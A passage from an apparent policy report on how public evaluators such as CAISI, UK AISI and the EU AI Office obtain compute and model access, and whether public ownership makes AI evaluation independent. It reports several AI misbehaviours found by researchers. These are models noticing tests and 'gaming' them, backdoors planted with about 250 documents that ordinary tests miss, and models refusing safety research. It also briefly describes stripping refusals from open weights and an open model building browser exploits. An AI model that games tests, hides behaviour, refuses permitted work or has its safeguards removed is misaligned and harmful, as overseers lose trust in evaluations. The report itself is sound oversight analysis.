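He gave it no power to demand a model. Its position is also less secure than the AI Office's, because a secretary can reshape it without a vote in Congress, unless the draft by Obernolte and Trahan becomes law.

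In the first agreements, made in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The joint tests with AISI followed within months. The companies can end this access without breaking any law.

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, about what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a little over two hours. The $10 million would have paid for about 180 of the 50-billion-token tests if CAISI had bought nothing else. Congress may have set a different limit for 2026 and 2027.

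Like the AI Office, CAISI buys some of its tests from outside. SecureBio (2026), announcing its part in the EU contract, mentions an earlier CAISI award for evaluations of biological threats. The AI Office and CAISI therefore rely on the same nonprofit for some of their most sensitive work. This could save money and make results easier to compare, but a weakness in SecureBio's methods could affect both evaluators.

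### CAISI's computers and NAIRR

CAISI depends on the computers of the developer or its cloud partner to test closed models, but it needs its own computing for open-weight models. When it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers under its own control, so it did not have to send its questions to DeepSeek.

The Energy Department is another possible source of computing. In November 2024 the institute set up a task force on AI and national security that included the department and ten of its national laboratories, along with defence, intelligence and health agencies. Some of those laboratories run supercomputers far larger than NAIRR's university machines and have staff who can work with nuclear secrets. The laboratories' membership of the task force does not show that CAISI has used their supercomputers.

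No formal link between CAISI and NAIRR was found in NSF's partner list or its guidance for applicants, though the two could cooperate without announcing it. The closest thing to a link is that CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has an advisory role in the NAIRR pilot. If the House bill became law, CAISI staff could apply for NAIRR time like other federal employees.

### Legal power, money and machines

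| | European AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Can order it under Article 92, with fines for refusal | By agreement with the developer |
| Known money | €9.08 million for outside contractors, in addition to its own staff | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 |
| Computers for closed models | The developer's or its cloud partner's, at a speed the Commission can set | The developer's or its cloud partner's, on agreed terms |
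| Other computers | Cloud support bought through the tender | Cloud servers |
| Reserved share of the public compute programme | None in EuroHPC's published rules | None found |

The AI Office's tender is worth about $10.4 million, and the CBRN contract runs for three years. If the other contracts do too, the Office spends about $3.5 million a year on contractors, roughly a third of CAISI's 2024 allowance. The difference in funding is smaller than this suggests, because CAISI's allowance also had to cover its staff, while the AI Office's 145 employees are paid separately.

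Legal power matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. A developer that gives CAISI only a few days with a model faces no penalty, whereas one that did the same to the AI Office could face a fine and an order to keep the model off the market. But voluntary access can come earlier. CAISI has tested models before release, when developers can still fix what the testers find, whereas under the lawyers' reading of the research exemption, the AI Office would have to wait until after release.

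## Open-weight models: what can be examined on public machines

The main difficulty in testing an open-weight model is finding enough chips, which public compute programmes can supply. Testing a closed model requires few chips, but it needs the developer's consent or a legal order.

The tester's questions stay private, and researchers can look inside the model or retrain it. The developer can't change or withdraw a file that someone else has copied, so a second team can check the first team's result on the same version.

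Researchers also don't need anyone's approval to run an experiment on an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The testers gave it security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model's safeguards might well have stopped the same test.

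### Fitting a trillion weights into memory

At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, so a model with a trillion weights fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Each chip in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs at least 11 chips.

vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the developers of a program for running large models, gives a minimum of 16 Nvidia H800 or H200 chips for a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That is more than the weights alone require, because the chips must also store results for text the model has already read, and the software splits a model most easily among 8 or 16 chips.

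Storing the weights at 4 bits roughly halves the requirement. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, part of the user manual for a shared Bulgarian cluster, explains how to run a later Moonshot model of the same size. The model's weights take about 640 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight H200s. Two of Isambard-AI's four-chip nodes could just hold them, with 128 gigabytes left over.

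Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is much larger. It has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026). The cloud company Hyperstack measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes and ran the model on 32 H100s, which cost $64 an hour in total. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives a minimum of eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Each node of Cambridge's Zenith has eight of these AMD chips, so on paper one node could run the model. Isambard-AI would need about seven of its 1,362 nodes to match the memory of Hyperstack's 32 chips.

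The table shows how long two of the public grants described earlier would keep each model running without a break.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Chips in the published setup | UK Gateway grant (10,000 GPU-hours) | EuroHPC Fast Lane grant (50,000 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 8 bits | About 1,000 GB | 16 H200s | 26 days | 130 days |
| Kimi K2.6, 4 bits | About 640 GB | 8 H200s | 52 days | 260 days |
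| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,561 GB | 32 H100s | 13 days | 65 days |

Both grants last at most three months, so a Fast Lane project could keep Kimi K2 running for the whole grant and have computing hours left over. In the United States, Nvidia usually gives a NAIRR project the equivalent of at least 32 chips for a month, and Hyperstack used 32 chips for Kimi K3.

The arithmetic is a smaller burden than the memory because these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion out of a trillion. By the rough method used earlier, the 50-billion-token test would take about 9,000 GPU-hours on Kimi K2, or about 450 if the chips store the results for repeated text. Kimi K2 would need less than half the GPU-hours of the larger Apertus model, despite having about 14 times as many weights. The real figure for Kimi K2 is probably higher, because chips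 running a mixture of experts spend a lot of time exchanging data.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

When a researcher loads a model onto a chip, no one else can use that chip, even between experiments. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), one of the five projects NSF chose to showcase NAIRR, avoids this by letting many researchers share one running copy of a model.

NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The service runs on machines that NSF already funds at the University of Illinois, so the grant doesn't have to buy a supercomputer. NDIF (2023) named Delta as the source of its computing, and NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* later described the newer DeltaAI as central to the project.

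A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. *NDIF*, a short account of the project's tools, describes NNsight, a software package that records these activations or changes them while the model is running. The researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or alter. The shared cluster runs the program inside the loaded model and sends back the results.

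The account compares this to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists learn what a part of the brain does from what patients can't do when it is damaged. For example, a researcher might record the activations while a model completes "The capital of France is", then paste them, one layer at a time, into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If replacing a particular layer's activations changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that layer was probably carrying the information about the country. A second tool, NNterp, lets researchers run the same experiment on models with different designs.

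NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists four models:

- Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion weights
- gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI
- gpt-j-6b, an older and smaller language model
- FLUX.1-Schnell, which generates images

Users can also ask for other models, including versions saved partway through training. At 16 bits, the Llama model takes up 810 gigabytes and needs at least nine chips of the kind in Isambard-AI. Ten groups with a copy each would need at least 90 chips.

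NDIF is the clearest case of a public machine giving outsiders something they cannot buy. It lets them examine models' activations, and no frontier developer sells that access to its closed models. But the models NDIF lists are well behind the frontier. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and has a seventh as many weights as Kimi K3. OpenAI's small open model may also work quite differently from the company's closed models.

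### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government's evaluator, CAISI, has tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025, beginning with DeepSeek's. (Its parent agency, NIST, has since renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.) In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's.

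DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. CAISI ran the weights on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud and used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To turn the results into one score, it borrowed a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

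CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from all the results at once, then scales the scores so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time.

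CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the model's low scores on other tests.

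The most detailed published test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It ran them at 8 bits because Z.ai seems to serve its customers at that precision. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower, so someone repeating the test with a different one could easily reach a different conclusion.

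GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. CAISI also tested how well it resists attack and misuse:

- None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model while it worked as an agent. An automated search for new attacks took longer to succeed than on other open models, but less time than on closed US ones.
- The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step.
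- It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models did.

CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, for instance by finding the pattern of activations that accompanies them and deleting it. A research group with a modest public grant could measure how the model behaves without its refusals.

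Ordinary tests may also miss deliberately hidden behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ from others in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A backdoor activates only when its trigger appears, and testers don't know which triggers to try. With the weights, they can look for a backdoor inside the model, though they may not find it.

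The test of Kimi K3 shows how evaluation can be limited without a model's weights. CAISI and AISI tested the model together after its launch on 16 July but before the release of its weights on 27 July, a date given in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited which tests the two bodies ran. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

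CAISI tested both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud chips, not on NAIRR's machines. Any public machine with enough memory and up-to-date software could have run the same tests.

### The gap measured in months

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. Each model got five attempts at 70 narrow hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also got ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

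On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. On the simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the narrow-task results more because it has many of those tasks and few simulated networks. AISI found in its work on token budgets that the 2.5-million-token cap is low enough to hide real ability, but when it raised the cap to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

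Other estimates vary with the subject and the model:

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | The best at each point since January 2026 | Overall | About 4 on average |

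Epoch AI published its hacking estimate on 16 October, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, or it may only look different on Epoch's tests. Epoch estimated the average gap in overall ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These estimates are not good evidence of a steady trend in either direction.

All these figures count from the day a closed model went on sale. Developers have their models for some time before that, so outsiders working on open weights are further behind the companies' internal models than the table shows.

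AISI's comparison needed little computing. The narrow tasks and The Last Ones could use at most about 1.9 billion tokens per model. On a model like Kimi K2, that would take roughly 340 GPU-hours, or 3% of a Gateway grant. A university group could get the GPU time, but it would not have AISI's tasks, which took experts a long time to build.

### What open models teach about closed ones

Methods carry over best from open models to closed ones. A team can give an open model a known fault, check whether its test finds the fault, and then use the test on a closed model with more confidence. Some facts about training probably carry over too. AISI found that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models across a wide range of sizes, which gives some reason to expect the same in larger models, though no outsider can check that on a closed one.

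Open models are a less reliable guide to ability, which can jump before they catch up with closed ones. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2, an open model released two months later, showed no such jump. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's software into attacks, it scored 21% against 57% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, another open model, never took full control of the program, the most serious kind of attack in that test, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Someone who studied only open models that summer would have concluded that AI could not yet carry out such attacks.

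Companies that sell closed models can monitor how people use them, block dangerous answers with separate filters and ban customers. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can impose those measures on every copy. A weak safeguard in GLM-5.2 is therefore no evidence that Claude's are weak, and Claude's safeguards, however strong, do nothing to stop someone misusing GLM-5.2.

Behaviour during tests is harder to judge. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A few months earlier, researchers working on these models would have missed a problem that closed models already had. They can now study it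 in open models, because they can read all of the models' reasoning and alter their activations, but the models' test results also deserve less trust than before.

Public weights also leave out much of what a researcher would want to know. NVIDIA's description of Kimi K3 lists the size, sources and collection method of its training data as undisclosed. A tester can find out what the model does, and sometimes which activations are responsible, but can't trace the behaviour back to the data. Projects such as Apertus, which published the means to rebuild its training data, make this possible, but their models are much less capable.

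The supply of strong open models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. The House committee concluded in November that the United States had no open-weight alternative competitive on price and performance. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. If China restricted future releases, testers would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but the models on public machines would fall further behind the closed ones each month.

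## Whether public ownership makes evaluation independent

The case for public computers as a safeguard is that evaluators need computing and usually get it from frontier developers or the developers' cloud partners, which can refuse them service, price them out or monitor their work. A publicly owned machine would take that power away from those companies. The argument is fairly strong for open-weight models and weak for closed ones. Even where it holds, the state that owns the machine gains some of the power that the companies lose.

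### Do evaluators need computing of their own?

Evaluators' need for chips varies greatly with the work. A demanding test of a closed model costs about $55,000 in usage and requires almost no chips of the tester's own, whereas training the 72 models in AISI's backdoor study would have taken about 225,000 GPU-hours.

Some evaluations need hardly any computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African languages, institutions or settings. One, a study led from Barcelona, used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade chip. African clinicians and researchers collected the images, but none of them designed the study or analysed the results. More chips would not have changed that, because the hospitals lacked the expertise and institutional support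 to do this work and had no authority over the design.

However, a single consumer chip cannot run a large open-weight model. Kimi K3 needed 32 H100s in Hyperstack's setup, and few university groups own that many. So the premise holds for people who test large open models or train models to study their faults, but mostly not for people who only query closed models.

### Do the suppliers have a stake in the result?

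Evaluators of closed models always depend on the developer, since only the developer and its partners can run the model. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, yet it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering.

The premise is weaker for chips. Companies such as Voltage Park and Hyperstack rent out AI chips without building frontier models, and CAISI tested Chinese models on cloud servers under its own control. An evaluator can look for a supplier that does no business with the developer it is testing, though this will exclude some of the largest cloud companies because they host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

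### What can a supplier do to an evaluator?

Rented computing is easy to withdraw. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a cloud company can restrict or shut off a customer at any stage, and that it already knows how much computing each customer uses. They wanted the US government to use this against dangerous customers, but a cloud company could also restrict or cut off an inconvenient evaluator. The company can tell from an evaluator's usage when a big evaluation is under way, but not what the test questions are.

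Developers can see evaluations more closely, because the questions pass through their own servers. According to Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a developer that gives auditors access and credits may still monitor them and can revoke that access. The auditors often cannot verify which version of the model they are testing. The EU's code of practice for AI developers encourages such credits, sometimes worth $1,000 or more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, $1,000 would pay for about 2% of the 50-billion-token test.

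Cloud companies can influence evaluators even if none has ever cut one off. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued in 2021 that researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to them losing access, even if nobody censors them. The best-known complaints from testers are about a different problem, mainly that developers give them too little time with a model.

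Adan and colleagues drew on that argument, and their cases offer some support for it. They recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing, money and model access behind it. African teams that designed their own evaluations but ran them on companies' credits reached only partial independence. One was Lelapa AI, a South African company that used eight chips through free Microsoft credits. The two projects that reached high independence controlled both the design and the resources. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that the result follows partly from their definition of independence, which included the ability to run and repeat tests.

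### Does public ownership remove the problem?

Neither of the two most independent projects in that sample relied on a public compute programme. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 GPU-hours. SAfriSenti, a benchmark from two Johannesburg universities, combined the universities' own hardware with time on Google's and Amazon's clouds, and had no outside funding. In both projects, no provider could withdraw the resources at its own discretion before the work was finished. A paid contract or an unconditional grant can give the same protection as a public supercomputer.

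Public owners can also refuse users and monitor them. UKRI can pause projects to make room for urgent national needs, NAIRR publishes who has received computing time, and EuroHPC's reviewers score each science proposal for innovation. Evaluators who move to a public machine therefore still depend on its owner. The move is still worthwhile when the private owner has a commercial interest in the result and the public owner does not. Whether a public owner has such an interest depends on the government.

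Ownership does have one advantage over renting, which is more reliable access to chips. Egan and Heim note that a seller cannot take back a chip it has exported or control how the buyer uses it. A government that buys its chips can therefore keep using them during a dispute with the supplier, at least until they need replacing.

### Is computing the scarce input?

Evaluators seem to worry less about computers than about other threats to their independence. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside AI companies. Its condition on independence covers ownership, commercial ties, payment that depends on findings and control over what evaluators publish, but doesn't mention computers.

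Access to models is scarcer than chips. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested a model's final version, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the incident at Hugging Face because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from how a company uses a model internally, or from gaps in its own monitoring. A public supercomputer, such as the one in Bristol, doesn't give outsiders the access they need to study these risks. Apollo, a testing organisation, has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator and would gain from the change it recommends, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

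Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. On a strict reading, METR's use of free tokens is a small operational dependence.

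OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. The company decided how much access to give, and a larger public computer would not have changed its decision.

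Skilled people are scarce too, and access to chips doesn't settle what makes a good test. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) describes widespread doubts about the science of evaluation.

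Advocates of public computing reasonably reply that computing helps to produce the skilled people oversight needs. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue that building AI gives public bodies practical experience they cannot get by regulating from a distance. In *Computing Commons*, a study for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) add that the shortage of computing in universities drives talented people into industry, which weakens outside assessment. Both effects are plausible, but they take years, and developers release new models every few months.

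For testing closed models, the European AI Office's legal right to demand access to a model is more useful than AISI's guaranteed computing hours, because legal power is the only input money cannot buy.

### Would a cloud contract or a levy do as well?

Suppose a government reserved 5% of Isambard-AI for evaluation. The machine has 5,448 chips and a year has 8,760 hours, so the share would be

5,448 × 8,760 × 0.05 ≈ 2.4 million GPU-hours a year,

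the equivalent of about 272 chips running without a break. It would be enough to run the 50-billion-token test about 120 times on a model with 70 billion weights, even at the slowest rate assumed earlier, or to train the 72 models of the backdoor study ten times over.

At $2 an hour, the same computing would cost about $4.8 million a year to rent, or roughly 5% of AISI's budget. Money is also more flexible, since the $4.8 million could instead pay for about 87 rounds of the test on GPT-6.2 Astra, which hours on Isambard-AI cannot provide. If ministers offered an evaluator either the hours or a secure budget of the same value, it should probably take the budget.

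The word "secure" matters because a finance ministry can cut a cloud budget in any year, while a share of a machine the government has already bought costs little extra in cash. Rental prices can also rise sharply when chips are short, as Anthropic's third-quarter bill showed. An evaluator with a long research programme therefore has some reason to prefer hours on a public machine to a cloud budget.

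A levy would take the money from the companies instead. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present system, in which developers choose and often pay their evaluators, with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that could not get a top rating for their securities from one agency went to another. They propose a law requiring developers to pay into a common fund, with a separate administrator choosing the evaluators. Companies could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick their own.

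Similar arrangements work elsewhere. Fees from publicly traded companies and brokers finance the US board that oversees auditors, and drug makers have paid fees for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Voluntary funds are less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

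The sums needed are small for the industry. A levy of 0.25% on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure alone would raise about $100 million a year at the late-2026 rate, more than AISI's whole budget. Kalkar and colleagues also address access to information, which funding alone would not secure. They would require companies to share the information that evaluators need, and would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. A levy with those powers would do more for tests of closed models than any public computer.

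### The public programmes' own suppliers

Of the three programmes, NAIRR depends most on AI companies. Davies and Vipra put the pilot's resources at $30 million of federal money and $80 million of private contributions, so companies supplied nearly three-quarters of the total. An evaluator who withholds a proposal from these companies protects the test plan but gives up most of the donated computing.

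The UK and EU machines depend on chip makers, mainly Nvidia and AMD. Neither company would gain much by obstructing a safety test. The dependence is mostly technical, since programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software don't run directly on other makers' chips. Davies and Vipra warn that many governments also rely on hardware companies to train their staff. They suggest that public facilities set aside some capacity to try out hardware from smaller firms, though evaluators with deadlines would not want to use untested hardware.

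Companies will run the gigafactories, and the public will own or buy a minority of the computing. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI entrepreneurs, asks EuroHPC in its letter *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) to reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud company holds a dominant position. The amended EuroHPC regulation allows such exclusions where foreign participation would harm the EU's interests or security. The Forum also requests priority access, which would benefit its members. Excluding these consortia would not fully protect an evaluator's independence, because a European consortium could still earn most of its income from a frontier developer.

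### The subsidy objection

Critics objected to NAIRR before it existed. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) advised the task force not to build shared computing. They argued that the government would have to license it from the large companies whose power it hoped to check, which would strengthen those companies and make them harder to regulate. Whittaker told FedScoop that, unless NAIRR changed fundamentally, it would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), published after the launch, AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical.

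The prediction has proved only partly true. In the pilot, companies donated computing, while five university-run systems provide the core, which the companies do not own. So far, the companies have mostly subsidised the researchers, though they can benefit too, since a researcher who learns on Azure may keep using it. The objection fits Britain's planned £250 million cloud contract better, because that money will go to commercial cloud providers. It also fits the gigafactories, where public purchases help private owners to borrow.

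AI Now and Data & Society wanted the money to go to neglected kinds of research, including law, anthropology, history and work by community groups on the harm AI systems do. This also matters for evaluation, because finding out how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants depends more on interviews and legal access than on GPU-hours. A programme that offers only computing does little to help with that.

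In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) defend public computing as support for public goods, which everyone can use and nobody can easily charge for. They have scientific knowledge in mind, but test results about dangerous models fit the definition just as well. They criticise NAIRR as too small. Tan and colleagues want public bodies to pay for running and adapting open models as well as training them, because weights alone are of little use to people without chips.

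Davies and Vipra stand between the two camps. They support public computing but warn that it can entrench the dominant companies unless governments also enforce competition, limit the influence of industry lobbying and attach conditions to free computing time. Possible conditions include publishing results, sharing trained models and carrying out safety tests. Safety tests are the most interesting of these for oversight. A start-up that received a million free GPU-hours could be required to have the model it trained tested by an outside body, which would cost a small fraction of the grant.

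### The state as landlord

In the UK, a single department has housed AISI, backed AI start-ups through the Sovereign AI unit and signed partnerships with developers. The government's roadmap guarantees computing to both AISI and the unit, which compete for time on Isambard-AI because it is nearly always full. In its first three months the unit received requests for 28 times the 5% share worked out above, so a minister who wants growth will always have other users for AISI's hours.

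A government that hopes a developer will invest in the country has a reason to prefer that its own evaluator not embarrass the company, which could affect the evaluator's findings. AISI's publications don't suggest that this has happened. For example, it reported that Anthropic's newest models often refused to help with safety research, although the government counts Anthropic as a partner. But outsiders cannot see results that AISI doesn't publish, so its record is only partly reassuring.

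Other governments have the same problem. CAISI's mission includes American competitiveness as well as security. The European Commission supervises frontier developers and also sits on the board that buys computing from the gigafactories. The gigafactories' customers may include the developers' cloud partners.

A state can be an acceptable owner of the computers evaluators use without being neutral, if it gives up some control in advance. Davies and Vipra suggest independent bodies to allocate computing, published criteria, and waiting periods before officials can join the companies they dealt with. Kalkar and colleagues would keep the body that approves evaluators separate from the evaluators, and suggest that this body may need protection from political shifts and government salary caps. For AISI, the simplest step would be a multi-year agreement with the University of Bristol, which runs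 the machine, that guarantees a fixed and published number of computing hours. Ministers could still break the agreement, but they would have to do so publicly.

### One evaluator or many

Some advocates would spread public computing among universities to avoid having a single state evaluator. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, offers a theory for this, drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom. She found that communities often manage shared resources such as fisheries well, and that several overlapping authorities can do better than one. Garrido-Merchán counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as shared resources of this kind. On that view, dividing computing hours among dozens of universities disperses the power to judge AI models, whereas reserving a share for a state evaluator concentrates that power in a body that answers to ministers.

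Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by national AI safety institutes, in which the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the scoring tools. In the third exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute taking part. Kenya's institute contributed tasks, but no published record shows it running a model. The researchers cannot prove that this division of work caused the scoring errors, but the people most likely to notice them had the least control over the tools.

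Yet handing out computing hours disperses less power than it seems to. In Ostrom's account, the people who use a shared resource help to make its rules, but in the public programmes officials and boards make most of them. Few developers would also be willing to show an unreleased model to forty universities. Spreading computing across many users can leave them all with too little. Tan and colleagues say that Europe divided its computing among so many national language models that none had enough to reach the frontier. That matters less for evaluation because the computing jobs are small. Many university teams could examine the same open-weight model and check each other's results, while one or two secure public bodies tested closed models before release.

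### Four designs compared

| Design | Who can still refuse | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share of a public machine | The government | Open-weight models and training experiments | One evaluator, dependent on ministers |
| Open call for evaluators | The reviewers | Many independent checks of open-weight models | Delay, and exposure of test plans |
| Usage credits on developers' servers | The developer | Ordinary tests of closed models | Monitoring and revocable access |
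| Secure room for closed weights | The developer, unless a law compels it | Inspecting or retraining closed models | Needs consent or legal force, and strict security |

The reserved share and the open call could use the same hours. The 2.4 million GPU-hours in the example would cover nearly 240 grants of 10,000 hours each. A call for evaluators would need to prevent developers and rival applicants from reading proposals, allow evaluators to keep test questions private, and deliver decisions within days. No existing programme combines these rules. EuroHPC's Fast Lane gives firms an answer within four working days, and extending it to public and nonprofit testers would require a policy change but no new hardware.

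Credits are the cheapest design and the least independent. They improve a good deal if someone other than the developer pays for them, such as a levy fund that buys usage at the public price. The developer would then have no donation to withdraw, but it would still own the servers and could limit what the tester sees. Only legal powers like the Commission's, which extend to switching off the developer's logging, address that remaining control.

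A secure room needs little equipment. Twenty-four Isambard-AI chips could hold a model with a trillion weights, and would cost about £1 million at the average price per chip the government paid for that machine. Guards, cleared staff and a separate building would cost more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the developer and the evaluator agree beforehand on access rights, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for evaluators. Clear access rights would stop a developer from narrowing a review once evaluators had started to find problems.

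Even so, a copy of the weights is only one version of a model. An evaluator has to work inside the company to examine earlier versions and how the company itself uses them.
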